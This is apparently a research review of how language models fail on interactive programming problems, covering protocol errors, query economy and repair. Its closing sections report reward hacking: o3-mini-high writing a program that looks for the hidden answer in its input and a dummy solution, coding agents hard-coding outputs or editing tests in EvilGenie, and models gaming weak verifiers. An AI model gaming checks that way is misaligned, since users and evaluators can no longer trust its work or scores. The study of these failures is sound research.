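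Some interaction mistakes appear under labels that Li and colleagues don't count as interaction-specific. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote `cin.flush()`, which tries to flush the input instead of the output. C++ has no such command, so the program got a compile error. Human contestants have the same misunderstanding, and one asked under MikeMirzayanov's guide whether they needed to flush `cin`.

In another example, a problem has several test cases, and the interactor prints "Correct" or "Wrong" after each answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's program didn't account for that word, so it tried to read it as the first number of the next test case and stopped early. The interactor then crashed while writing to the ended program, and the harness recorded a runtime error even though the program had exited normally.

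The table may also understate the shares of overruns, because protocol errors take precedence over budget overruns in the published order of labels. In the stolen books problem, the interactor replies −1 to the 151st query, and the solver should then exit. If it does, the interactor receives no answer and reports a protocol error, so the run would be labelled a protocol error even though an overrun caused it.

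In the comments on MikeMirzayanov's guide, one user proposed a separate verdict for exceeding the query limit. Another saw no reason for it, because contestants don't learn why their answers are wrong on ordinary problems either. That may be reasonable in a contest, but a benchmark meant to diagnose why models fail needs the extra detail.

### Four failures in code

Li and colleagues print parts of the failed programs, which show how small some of the mistakes are.

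GPT-OSS-120B's program for Codeforces problem 2181C begins by reading a list of edges, the lines that join the points of a graph. In simplified form:

```
cin >> m;
repeat m times: cin >> u >> v;
```

The interactor never sends this list. The program waits for it and sends none of its eight permitted queries, so the run ends as idle. The model had written that it was assuming an offline version of the problem, although the prompt stated in capital letters that the problem was interactive. One possible reason, which Li and colleagues don't test, is that Codeforces statements can include the hack format, and a model might mistake it for the real input.

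A second program by GPT-OSS-120B, for problem 1979F, sent 2,868 queries before it stalled. Each normal reply consists of two numbers, but after an invalid query or an overrun the interactor may send only −1. The program reads both numbers before it checks for that case:

```
cin >> v >> u;
if (v == -1) return 0;
```

If −1 arrives alone, the program waits forever for the second number. ICPC's notes warn contestants that any attempt to read more than the judge has sent will stall, whatever the reason. The remedy is to read v, check it, and only then read u:

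```
cin >> v;
if (v == -1) return 0;
cin >> u;
```

Li and colleagues call this explanation plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, the corrected program would exit promptly but still fail, because something must have caused the interactor to send −1. The label would change from idle to a protocol error or an overrun.

The third case is the answer that GPT-5.2's program printed without flushing. The task concerns a row of lilies and roses. The solver has to find a point in the row with as many lilies to its left as roses to its right, in up to 100 test cases per run. The program gives its answer like this:

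```
cout << "answer " << k << "\n";
```

In C++, `"\n"` only starts a new line, while `endl` also flushes the output. Both this program and GPT-5.2's successful program for the stolen books turn off the automatic flush with `cin.tie(nullptr)`, but the successful one ends every message with `endl`.

This mistake would be harmless in a problem with a single test case. A program flushes its output automatically when it ends, so the last answer always gets through, as a commenter on MikeMirzayanov's guide points out. The prompt may have contributed, because it told models to flush "after every query" and didn't mention answers, although the problem statement required flushing after both.

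In the fourth case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent a query in the middle of its answer. The task gives the distance from Earth to each of n stars and asks for the squared distances between all pairs. The solver can measure up to 300 pairs with the command "measure". It must then print "answer", followed by nothing but the distances. For two stars, the program does this:

```
cout << "answer" << endl;
cout << ask_dist_sq(1, 2) << endl;
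```

The function `ask_dist_sq` measures the distance by sending a query, but the program calls it only on the second line, after announcing its answer. The interactor therefore receives the word "measure" where it should get a number, and reports a protocol error. The program would be correct for two stars if it made the measurement first and stored the result. It requests the right measurement, and this case needs only one of the 300 queries, but it prints the two messages in the wrong order.

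### Another sample, a worked example or a second try

If many failures are slips like these, a model might avoid them by trying again. Li and colleagues describe two programs that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for a problem that allows two queries. Both use the same strategy and search for two suitable positions to query. When the search finds none, one program sends the placeholder −1 as a position and gets a protocol error, while the other falls back on positions 1 and 2, which make a valid query.

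Li and colleagues compared three ways of giving models more help or more chances. The first sampled five independent programs. The second did the same but added a solved interactive problem to the prompt. In the third, the model got feedback from each failed run and revised its program, for up to five rounds. The third method follows ICPC-Eval by Xu and colleagues, who argue that pass@k doesn't capture a model's ability to reflect on its work. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

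| Model | Five samples | Five samples with a worked example | Five rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.5 | 71.4 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 51.3 | 50.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.2 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.1 | 14.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-14B-NonThinking | 3.7 | 5.6 | 1.9 |

The worked example changed the results by at most about two points. The paper gives no failure labels for this test, so it doesn't show which mistakes the example prevented.

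Repair's lower scores don't show that it did worse than independent sampling for GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, because the two methods were probably scored on different problems. The published repair figures correspond to whole numbers of solved problems if the test included all 322, whereas the five-sample scores fit the 298 that aren't IOI tasks. GPT-5.2 would then have solved 218 of 322 problems with repair and 210 of 298 with independent samples. On those 298, the two methods would be level if eight of the 218 were IOI tasks, and repair would be ahead if fewer were. For the three weaker configurations, independent sampling was better however many IOI tasks they solved.

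The same figures show which failures repair removed. This table gives the number of problems after the first round and after the fifth:

| Result | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Qwen3-14B-NonThinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 171 → 218 | 116 → 158 | 3 → 6 |
| Wrong answer | 92 → 65 | 135 → 106 | 160 → 186 |
| Protocol error | 21 → 4 | 20 → 5 | 55 → 35 |
| Budget overrun | 17 → 14 | 19 → 16 | 9 → 10 |
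| Idle | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 35 → 13 |
| Compile error | 6 → 1 | 18 → 4 | 46 → 8 |
| Runtime error | 2 → 14 | 3 → 26 | 5 → 57 |
| Time or memory limit | 10 → 5 | 8 → 6 | 9 → 7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that repair mainly fixes execution failures, such as compile and protocol errors. This is true proportionally, since GPT-5.2 eliminated about four fifths of its protocol errors but less than a third of its wrong answers. However, its wrong answers fell the most in absolute numbers, by 27, so feedback must have helped with more than compile and protocol errors.

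Budget overruns hardly changed for any of the models. A model can learn from feedback that its program sent too many queries, but it then has to find a method that uses fewer, which is usually much harder than correcting a message.

Runtime errors rose sharply for all five configurations, which the paper doesn't discuss. For Qwen3-14B-NonThinking, repair removed 38 compile errors, 22 idle runs and 20 protocol errors, but added 52 runtime errors and 26 wrong answers. The model solved only three more problems, so its repaired programs usually just failed in another way. The figures don't track individual programs, so some runtime errors may have replaced failures that were already close to a crash.

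### Templates and other languages

A simpler remedy is to supply the code that handles the messages. Li and colleagues wrote a short template for each of four languages, with instructions to flush after each query and to stop if the reply is −1. In tests with five models, the templates raised pass@1 in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and language and lowered it in nine. GPT-5.2 gained 1.5 points in C++ and lost 0.6 in Python, 2.0 in Java and 1.0 in Go.

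The template helped most with DeepSeek-V3.2's Python programs, whose score more than doubled. Li and colleagues report that Python programs without a template stalled more often, and that the template mainly reduced such failures. One likely reason is that C++ programmers often end a line with `endl`, which flushes the output, while Python's `print` needs an extra instruction to flush. Human contestants run into the same problem. Under MikeMirzayanov's guide, one user asked why Codeforces had rejected a three-line Python program as idle. The program printed 1 and waited for a reply without flushing the output.

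Switching to Java or Go caused more compile errors, especially for weaker models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking scored 33.2% in C++, but in Go it scored only 24.2% without the template and 28.5% with it. A template can ensure that queries reach the interactor, but it leaves the choice of queries to the model. Apart from the language-specific failures, wrong answers remained the main reason programs failed.

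## How economically do models and agents use their queries?

A benchmark can measure how economically a solver uses its queries by awarding more points for fewer queries, as *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) does, or by fixing the number of queries and testing how much the solver has learned from them. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach with a benchmark called ORACLE, in which the model makes the queries itself instead of writing a program to make them. Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't measure economy, because a solver gets the same credit whether it uses three queries or the whole budget. A budget-overrun rate shows only how often programs exceed the limit.

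### Points for fewer queries

FrontierCS began with 107 algorithmic problems, mostly adapted from programming contests, and 49 research problems. Of the algorithmic problems, 51 are interactive, more than twice as many as in LiveOIBench. No problem has a known best solution that a program could compute in practice, so programs get a score from 0 to 100. A trivial solution marks the bottom of the scale and a human expert's solution usually marks the top. Programs must stay within time and memory limits, but running faster normally doesn't raise their score.

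In the problem *Permutation Guess*, the interactor hides the numbers 1 to 1,000 in some order. The solver sends a list of 1,000 numbers, in which it may repeat numbers, and learns how many are in the right position. A solver that gives the wrong final order scores zero. Otherwise, if it used Q queries,

```
score = 100 × (Q_base − Q) / (Q_base − Q_ref)
```

with negative scores raised to 0 and scores above 100 cut to 100. Q_base is about 10,000, the number of queries that a simple binary search needs. Q_ref is about 6,000, the number that the experts' divide-and-conquer solution needs. A solver that uses 8,000 queries therefore scores 50, and every 40 queries saved are worth one point. A correct solver that uses 12,000 queries scores 0, the same as an incorrect one.

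To find the number 7 by binary search, a solver can put 7 in half of the positions and fill the rest with a number whose position it already knows. The reply then shows which half contains the 7. At ten queries per number, finding 1,000 numbers takes 10,000 queries. A solver that skips positions whose numbers it already knows needs only about 9,000, which is worth about 25 points.

Scores have an upper limit, so a solver that uses 5,000 queries scores no more than one that uses 6,000. The counting bound rules out only solutions with fewer than 856 queries, so it may be possible to use far fewer than the experts do. The FrontierCS project page describes an option to report scores without the upper limit.

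### Seven queries that added nothing

Mang and colleagues compare an expert's program with one by GPT-5 on a small case where the hidden order of four numbers is 1 4 3 2. They count 5 steps for the expert's program and 12 for GPT-5's, including the final answer, so the programs sent 4 and 11 queries. The table adds a count of how many of the 24 possible orders still fit all the replies.

| Query | Expert | Reply | Orders left | GPT-5 | Reply | Orders left |
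|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 2 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 3 2 2 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 3 4 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 2 2 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 4 1 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 2 3 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 2 2 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 2 3 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | | | | 3 2 3 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | | | | 3 2 3 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | | | | 3 2 3 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | | | | 3 3 3 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | | | | 3 2 2 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | | | | 2 3 2 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | | | | 4 2 2 2 | 1 | 1 |

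After two queries, both programs could narrow the possibilities to the same four orders. GPT-5's first query would have returned 2 if the second number were 3, and 0 if it were 2. The reply was 1, so the second number had to be 1 or 4. Its second query showed that the first number was also 1 or 4. So the 1 and 4 were in the first two positions, and the 2 and 3 in the last two.

After that, only two of GPT-5's nine remaining queries, the fifth and the eleventh, produced new information. Four were exact repeats, which can't help when the hidden order is fixed, and the replies to the other three already followed from earlier ones. So GPT-5's program got all its information from four queries, as many as the expert's program sent. It wasted the rest because it didn't use everything that could be deduced from the replies, much as GPT-4.1's program for the stolen books never used the total it had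 stored.

This is a single case with four numbers, and Mang and colleagues don't report GPT-5's score on the full problem. The waste could be larger or smaller with 1,000 numbers.

### What the FrontierCS scores show

In the first published test, each model wrote its program in one attempt, without running any code. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 29.4 points on the 107 algorithmic problems, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 15.0 and GPT-5 Thinking 10.9. Human experts averaged 95.4. Gemini scored above zero on 65% of the problems and averaged about 45 on those. When its programs beat the trivial solution, they usually achieved less than half of the human solution's improvement over it.

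Mang and colleagues don't report a separate score for interactive problems. Gemini's overall score is consistent with an average anywhere from 0 to about 62 on the 51 interactive problems.

A separate score would still not measure query use alone, because some interactive problems reward something else. In one, the solver plays two-player poker against an opponent with a fixed strategy and has to act on the cards it sees. Its score depends on its average profit per hand, and it gets no credit for making fewer queries. GPT-5 scored 25 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36, which correspond to profits of about 9.9 and 10.7 chips per hand. A simple human strategy, which bets everything when the estimated chance of winning is above 75%, scored 54, or about 12 chips per hand.

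The project's leaderboard of 29 January 2026 covers 172 algorithmic problems. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 33.1 on a single attempt and GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 32.4, compared with a human reference of 87.0. Gemini's increase over its earlier score doesn't show progress, because the model is the same and the set of problems is larger. The leaderboard has no separate figures for interactive problems. In October 2026, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *FrontierCS 2* that agents were still below the top human experts on the original benchmark.

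### What changes when the model asks the questions

A submitted program can respond to replies only in ways that the model wrote into it before the first query. GPT-5.2's program for the stolen books could handle a total of zero only because it already contained a branch for that case. If the model had been making the queries itself, it could have worked out a new method after seeing the zero.

In the earlier definition, a program's next query is S_qry(τₜ₋₁), where τₜ₋₁ is the exchange so far and S_qry is code that stays the same throughout the run. Yin and colleagues write the next query as M(Hₜ₋₁), where M is the model and Hₜ₋₁ is again the exchange so far. The formulas have the same form, but the model can change its whole approach after each reply, whereas the program can only follow the rules it already contains.

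This flexibility uses many tokens, the small units of text that a model generates. Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 11,700 reasoning tokens per turn on ORACLE's easy circuits. At that rate, the 6,000 queries in the experts' solution to *Permutation Guess* would take about 70 million tokens for a single hidden order. A program can send those queries without the model generating more tokens, and it also works for other hidden orders.

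A model without tools must also do its own calculations. Yin and colleagues attribute the models' limited progress on physics tasks mainly to poor calculation. They tested models without tools and left agents with tools to later research, so their results don't show what a model could do if it wrote and ran code between questions.

### Ten questions about a hidden circuit

ORACLE has 96 environments, 51 easy and 45 hard. Each one hides a piece of code, a logic circuit, a physical system, a cipher, the answer to a puzzle, or an opponent's strategy in a game. The model explores the environment for a fixed number of turns and then answers test questions about it. The main budgets are 10 turns with one attempt at each question, and 20 turns with two attempts. In the games, a turn is a complete game of several rounds, and the model gets only one or two turns.

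A circuit has several input wires that each carry a 0 or a 1, and gates that operate on these values. An AND gate returns 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate returns 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. On each turn, the model chooses a value for every input wire and receives the output of every gate. It then must predict all the gates' outputs for ten new sets of input values.

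In one run on a circuit with eight wires, OpenAI's o4-mini first set all the wires to 0. It then turned on each wire alone and used its last query to turn on the first two together. It got none of the test questions right.

This plan can't distinguish some circuits. Suppose a circuit has an AND gate that joins either wires 3 and 4 or wires 5 and 6. The gate returns 0 for all ten of o4-mini's queries in both cases, so the replies can't show which wires it joins. The single query 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 would distinguish the two cases, because the gate would return 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

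Yin and colleagues criticise o4-mini's queries as exhaustive and inefficient, but they recommend nearly the same queries in their appendix. They propose setting all the wires to 0 and then turning on each wire alone, and they say this is enough for circuits without long chains of gates. The AND gate is a counterexample, so their estimates of the minimum number of queries are not a reliable standard for judging the models.

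Some budgets may also be too small for any strategy to succeed. According to an estimate in the appendix, one hard circuit, which adds numbers, needs 11 to 14 queries. If that is right, a model could choose its queries well and still fail after ten turns.

### How well the models did

Yin and colleagues tested 19 models in July and August 2025. OpenAI's o3 came first in five of the six task types with the smaller budget and in four with the larger one. It averaged above 70% accuracy on most types of easy environment and about 40% on most types of hard environment.

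These scores measure economy differently from FrontierCS. The test questions start only after the model has used all its turns, so a model that understands the circuit after three queries scores no higher than one that needs all ten. Yin and colleagues also define an efficiency ratio: the theoretical minimum number of queries divided by the number used, or zero if the model gets any test question wrong. A model that succeeds with ten queries when two were enough gets 0.2. But when every model has to use its full allowance, the ratio can't distinguish a model that could have stopped early from one that couldn't.

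Yin and colleagues also tested students of mathematics, physics and computer science, in some cases on only two or three environments. With ten turns and one attempt, the students scored 100% on easy ciphers and 67% on hard ones, compared with 64% and 0% for the best model. They also did much better on puzzles. The paper's figures for circuits don't support its conclusion that humans did significantly better on everything except code. The students scored 67% on both easy and hard circuits, while the best model scored 70% and 47%. With the larger budget, the best model was ahead on hard circuits, by 83% to 67%.

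### Did larger budgets help?

When the budget grew from 10 turns and one attempt to 20 turns and two attempts, average accuracy rose by more than 10% on code, circuits and puzzles but hardly changed on physics, ciphers and games. Yin and colleagues take the lack of improvement on ciphers and games as a sign that models explore inefficiently. However, this comparison can't separate the effect of the extra turns from that of the second attempt.

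They also report accuracy with other budgets, which allows a cleaner comparison for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Environments | 5 turns, 1 attempt | 10 turns, 1 attempt | 30 turns, 2 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy circuits | 30.0% | 62.0% | 88.0% |
| Hard circuits | 17.0% | 37.0% | 58.0% |
| Easy ciphers | 23.9% | 30.7% | 55.7% |
| Hard ciphers | 11.1% | 8.3% | 2.8% |

The first two columns differ only in the number of turns. The extra turns doubled Gemini's accuracy on circuits but made little difference on ciphers. Five turns may have been too few for circuits, since one easy circuit requires a minimum of six to nine queries, according to the appendix.

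The increase from ten turns to 30 is harder to interpret. If a second attempt succeeded as often as the first, it alone would raise 62% to 86%, 37% to 60% and 30.7% to 52%. These figures are close to those in the last column, so the 20 additional turns may have added little. But a model that gets a question wrong once is probably more likely than usual to get it wrong again, in which case the second attempt would explain less of the increase and the extra turns more.

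Yin and colleagues' claim that more turns don't usually increase accuracy significantly is too strong for circuits. Their results fit better with the view that a model needs a minimum number of turns and makes poor use of many of the turns beyond that.

### Do the models adapt to the replies?

Yin and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini on circuits and ciphers under two conditions. In one, the model got each reply before it chose the next query. In the other, it got all the replies after its last query, so it had to choose its queries without feedback. Each model did about equally well under both conditions. They conclude that even the best models can't adapt their strategy efficiently.

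The transcripts partly support this. With immediate feedback on a zigzag cipher, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent four single letters and then short words such as "cat", "book" and "banana". The usual zigzag cipher rearranges the letters of a message. If this one does too, a single letter reveals nothing. Once Gemini saw the single letters come back unchanged, it could have switched to messages such as "abcdef", which would show where each letter goes. With an added instruction to reflect on earlier feedback, Gemini's accuracy rose on easy circuits and hard ciphers but fell on hard circuits and easy ciphers.

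However, equal scores could also mean that adaptation doesn't help much on these tasks. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so one well-chosen message reveals the rule, with or without feedback. A better test would use a task where adaptation is certain to matter, such as the earlier problem of guessing a number up to a million. That problem takes 20 queries if the solver can adapt, but 999,999 if it has to fix all its guesses in advance. A model that did equally badly on it under both conditions would be failing to adapt.

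### Revising a program between runs

A model can also write a program, see its score and revise it. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 rounds on each of the 172 algorithmic problems in FrontierCS, using a system that also changes how it selects earlier programs to build on. The best programs averaged 62.6 points, almost twice Gemini 3.0 Pro's score for a single attempt. The comparison is loose because the underlying models may differ. The average also again combines all problem categories.

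The search that produces these programs uses many queries, even though each program may use relatively few. The score for *Permutation Guess* counts only the queries in a program's own run. If the search tried 100 versions and each used between 6,000 and 10,000 queries per test case, the total would be between 600,000 and a million per test case.

*LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of the search in dollars. Its agent keeps notes on what it has tried and can look up any earlier program and its result. On 49 FrontierCS problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent spent $0.24 per problem to pass the final score of AdaEvolve, a competing method that spent $0.35. Better use of earlier results made the search cheaper, but the paper doesn't show whether the agent's programs used fewer queries.

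FrontierCS results provide only weak evidence for the expected advantage of agents that can run code over models that write a program in one go. In Inspect Evals' *Frontier-CS*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government evaluation suite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 20.7 points as an agent with tools and 11.9 in a single pass. Each average comes from 43 problems, not necessarily the same ones, and the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors. The developers later corrected the agents' instructions for interactive problems but didn't repeat the test.

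The ORACLE and original FrontierCS results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved quickly since then. ARC-AGI-3 gives an idea of the pace, although it is not a coding benchmark. It tests agents in interactive environments where the number of actions matters. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve all its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who also reports 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Current models may therefore explore much better than those Yin and colleagues tested.

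## Do models try to exploit the interface?

At least one model has tried to exploit the interface. Zheng and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini-high an interactive problem from the 2025 ICPC Asia Pacific Championship, and the model wrote a program that looks for the hidden data in its own input instead of sending queries. This can't work on the real judge. Zheng and colleagues call it reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the score's designers did not intend. The model may also have misunderstood how the judge would run its program.

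### A hidden expression and 500 queries

In Codeforces' *Minus Operator* (problem 2073E), the interactor holds an expression made up of x's, brackets and minus signs, where a − b is 1 if a is 1 and b is 0, and otherwise 0. The interactor tells the solver only n, the number of x's, which is between 3 and 200. In each query, the solver sets every x to 0 or 1, and the interactor returns the value of the whole expression. The solver may send up to 500 queries before it prints the expression.

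For n = 3 there are only two possible expressions, and a single query that sets every x to 1 tells them apart:

```
((1 − 1) − 1) = (0 − 1) = 0
(1 − (1 − 1)) = (1 − 0) = 1
```

For n = 200 there are about 10^116 expressions. Each reply is 0 or 1, so by the counting bound a solver needs at least 386 queries.

The problem could be solved as intended within the query budget, though with little room for waste. The judges' solution, given in *Problem Analysis* (Sabili, Kusumoto and colleagues, 2025), works out the brackets around each x from left to right. It uses values that reduce the known part of the expression to a simple chain, 1 − (1 − (1 − …, so that the replies depend on the brackets around the next x. This takes two queries for each x, plus one for every two brackets that close after it, rounded up. The total is at most 2.5n, or 500 queries for n = 200.

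### Looking for the answer in the input

The program by o3-mini-high relies on the hack format, in which contest users write out the hidden data when they "hack" each other's programs. In *Minus Operator*, a natural hack format would be n followed by the expression, such as 3 and then ((x-x)-x). The interactor would read both but send the solver only n.

The model's program expects to receive both. In simplified form:

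```
read n
if another piece of text can be read:
    print "answer" and that text
else:
    print "answer" and a default expression with n x's
```

The program reads n and then tries to read a string into a variable called `hidden`. If it gets one, it prints the string as its answer. If the input has ended, it prints a default guess with all the opening brackets on the left, such as (((x-x)-x)-x) for n = 4. It never sends a query.

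| What the program receives after n | What it does |
|---|---|
| The hidden expression | Copies it and is correct |
| The end of the input | Prints the default guess |
| Nothing yet, because the interactor is waiting for a query | Waits, and prints nothing |

The last row describes the real judge. After sending n, the interactor waits for a query, while the program waits for text that the interactor never sends. The default guess doesn't help, because the program reaches it only if the read fails. On Codeforces, the likely verdict is "Idleness limit exceeded".

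The guess would rarely have been right anyway, since it matches only one of the two possible expressions for n = 3, one of five for n = 4, and one of about 10^116 for n = 200.

The program would appear to work in one place on Codeforces, the "Custom invocation" page, where users can try out their code. MikeMirzayanov warns that this page has no access to the interactor. A user who typed 3 and ((x-x)-x) there would get the expression back, but this would show only that the program can copy its input.

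### What the model wrote about its program

The model described its approach openly. It called the full solution extremely challenging and proposed using the "hack mode" as another acceptable way to pass. It claimed that both local testing and hacks provide the hidden expression after n. It acknowledged that a program in a real contest would use up to 500 queries, and called its default guess "the best we can do without an interactive judge".

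The model seems to have come up with the idea of a hack mode itself. The problem statement doesn't describe a hack format, although it mentions a local testing tool that comes with input files. The model also can't have remembered this problem from training, because o3-mini's training data ends in September 2023, according to Zheng and colleagues, and the contest was on 1 March 2025, according to jonathanirvin's announcement, *Live online mirror of The 2025 ICPC Asia Pacific Championship*. The model nevertheless wrote that this had been a very hard problem on Codeforces.

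### A dummy solution

In another attempt at the same problem, o3-mini-high wrote a program that handles only n = 3 properly. For that size, it sends the query 111 and uses the reply to pick the right expression. For every other size, it sends no queries and prints the default guess.

The model described n = 3 as the sample case, but the statement has a second sample, with n = 4 and the hidden expression ((x-x)-(x-x)). The program answers (((x-x)-x)-x) on that sample and fails.

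Zheng and colleagues report that the model produced this program after less than a minute of thinking, much less than it spent on other kinds of problem. With a little more effort, it could have solved every case up to n = 8. There are at most 256 possible queries at those sizes, so a program could send them all and compare the replies with those each possible expression would give (there are 429 expressions for n = 8). That program would make use of the query budget, though it would still fail on larger cases.

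This second response is better described as giving up than as an exploit, because the model's program doesn't look for hidden data and the model admitted that its program was almost certainly wrong for many expressions.

### Reward hacking or a mistake about the judge?

Zheng and colleagues suggest, but don't test, several reasons for the two responses. The model's training may not have emphasised interactive problems, so it may turn to exploits or minimal programs when it can't find a solution it can verify. It may also match problems to familiar code templates, none of which fits.

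The model's output is the best evidence for reward hacking. It indicated that the intended solution would use queries and that the expression was supposed to be hidden. It also put "passing" in quotation marks and referred to taking advantage of the hack mode.

But it also wrote that there was no interactive judge. The model itself had no judge to interact with, since it was answering through OpenAI's API without tools and couldn't run anything, but its program would interact with one when Codeforces ran it. If the model confused its own situation with the program's, it may have treated reading the expression from the input as the only way to produce a correct answer.

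GPT-OSS-120B made a similar mistake in InteractBench, where one of its programs waited for a list of edges that the interactor never sends. Li and colleagues treat this as a misreading of the task, so two research teams have labelled much the same behaviour in code differently. However, GPT-OSS-120B wrote that it was assuming an offline version of the problem, whereas o3-mini-high presented its program as a way round a problem it found too hard.

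The two readings are compatible. Most plausibly, o3-mini-high concluded that it could not produce the intended solution, looked for another way to pass, and was wrong about what its program would receive.

A further experiment could show which part matters more by giving the model easy interactive problems with the same kind of statement. If the model believes that no interactor will run, it should look for hidden data in these problems too. If it looks for hidden data only when it can't solve a problem, it should send proper queries instead.

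Researchers could also state in the prompt that the program will receive nothing after n until it sends a query. If the attempts stopped, a misunderstanding probably caused them. If they continued, a misunderstanding could still be the cause, because GPT-OSS-120B misread its problem even though the prompt stressed that it was interactive. Researchers could then ask the model separately what it expects its program to read after n. Zheng and colleagues print the model's final responses but not its reasoning, and two responses to one problem are too few to settle the question.

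### Idle verdicts are not a count of exploits

The paper offers one indirect clue to how common such programs were. Its experts examined 125 failed submissions by o3-mini and 125 by human contestants with similar ratings. They found a spike in "Idleness limit exceeded" verdicts for o3-mini, which they trace to its peculiar behaviour on interactive problems. (The paper refers to the model behind these submissions as both o3-mini and o3-mini-high.)

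The program that waits for the hidden expression would get this verdict, so similar programs may account for part of the spike. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't report how many of the idle programs looked for hidden data. A program that forgets to flush its output gets the same verdict, and the prompt didn't remind models to flush. The experts found input and output format errors only in human submissions. That would be evidence against forgotten flushes as an explanation for the spike if the experts classed them as format errors, but the paper doesn't specify whether they did.

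The spike could also miss some of the behaviour. The dummy solution flushes its output correctly and would get "wrong answer".

Zheng and colleagues write only that the model "sometimes" exploits the hack mode, and they give no rate. InteractBench can't provide a rate either, because none of its eight failure labels is for exploits. Its harness would label the program that waits for the expression as idle and the dummy solution as a wrong answer, and it would count a successful exploit as a solved problem.

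InteractBench is large enough to measure how often models try to exploit the interface. If a model tried an exploit on 1% of problems, one attempt at each of the 322 problems would produce about three cases, and the chance of seeing none would be only 4%. With the 21 interactive problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, that chance would be 81%. Anyone with the sampled programs could search them for attempts to read more than the protocol provides, but would also need the model's explanations to distinguish exploits from misunderstandings.

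### Exploit rates on ordinary contest problems

Researchers have measured exploits more carefully on batch problems. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave a coding agent 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, each in a folder that also contained most of the tests and the script that runs them. Instead of solving the problem, the agent could copy expected outputs into its program or change the tests. Automated checks and language-model judges flagged suspicious runs, and a person reviewed them.

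Gabor and colleagues distinguish clear exploits from heuristic solutions, which use a structured approach that passes many tests but doesn't solve the problem in general. They also separate nine ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some valid outputs or contradict the problem statement. The table gives the number of runs of each kind.

| Result | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
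|---|---|---|---|
| Clear exploits, 145 unambiguous problems | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Heuristic solutions, 145 unambiguous problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Clear exploits, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Heuristic solutions, 9 ambiguous problems | 1 | 2 | 0 |

On the unambiguous problems, the three agents exploited the tests in 5 of 435 runs, or about 1%. On the ambiguous ones, they did so in 9 of 27 runs, or a third. The sample includes only nine ambiguous problems, but the difference is large. A simple explanation is that a program often can't pass an ambiguous problem's tests without exploiting them, so an agent that keeps trying has few other options.

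o3-mini-high described its own situation in much the same way, as a task that it couldn't complete honestly without an interactive judge. If the comparison holds, a benchmark that included interactive problems without working interactors would do more than fail correct programs. It might also encourage models to cheat.

The dummy solution would probably count as heuristic under these definitions, since one of Gabor and colleagues' examples is a program that handles small inputs and returns a fixed answer for the rest. The other program, from o3-mini-high, is harder to classify because they count reading the test file for the answers as a clear exploit, but this program only reads its ordinary input in case the answer is there.

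*EvilGenie* also shows why a count should include failed attempts. When Claude Sonnet 4 hard-coded expected outputs in its programs for unambiguous problems, it covered only a few of the tests, and some of these programs failed even the visible tests. A study that examined only accepted programs would have missed these attempts and o3-mini-high's.

These rates don't apply directly to interactive problems, which LiveCodeBench filters out. The agents in *EvilGenie* could also open and edit the test files, whereas a contest solver can only exchange messages with the interactor.

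### Newer models

o3-mini dates from January 2025, so its behaviour may say little about current models. Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a common set-up. They found no clear overall trend over time, although the rate fell among successive Anthropic reasoning models. They caution that the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so newer models may simply have less need to cheat on them and might still do so on harder tasks.

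Some evidence suggests that models exploit the checker more often on harder problems. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule that explains why some trains travel east and others west. Their basic checker tested only whether the rule gave the right direction for the listed trains, so a model could pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one. Across all models, there were 40 such shortcuts in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, with none at the lowest setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. By contrast, o3-mini-high wrote its dummy solution after unusually little reasoning. This suggests that giving up early and finding a shortcut are separate problems.

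Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a model, changing only the checker used for rewards. The copy trained with the weak checker learned to take shortcuts, and the one trained with a stricter checker did not. This makes it plausible that training can produce behaviour like o3-mini-high's, but doesn't show that training caused it in that case.

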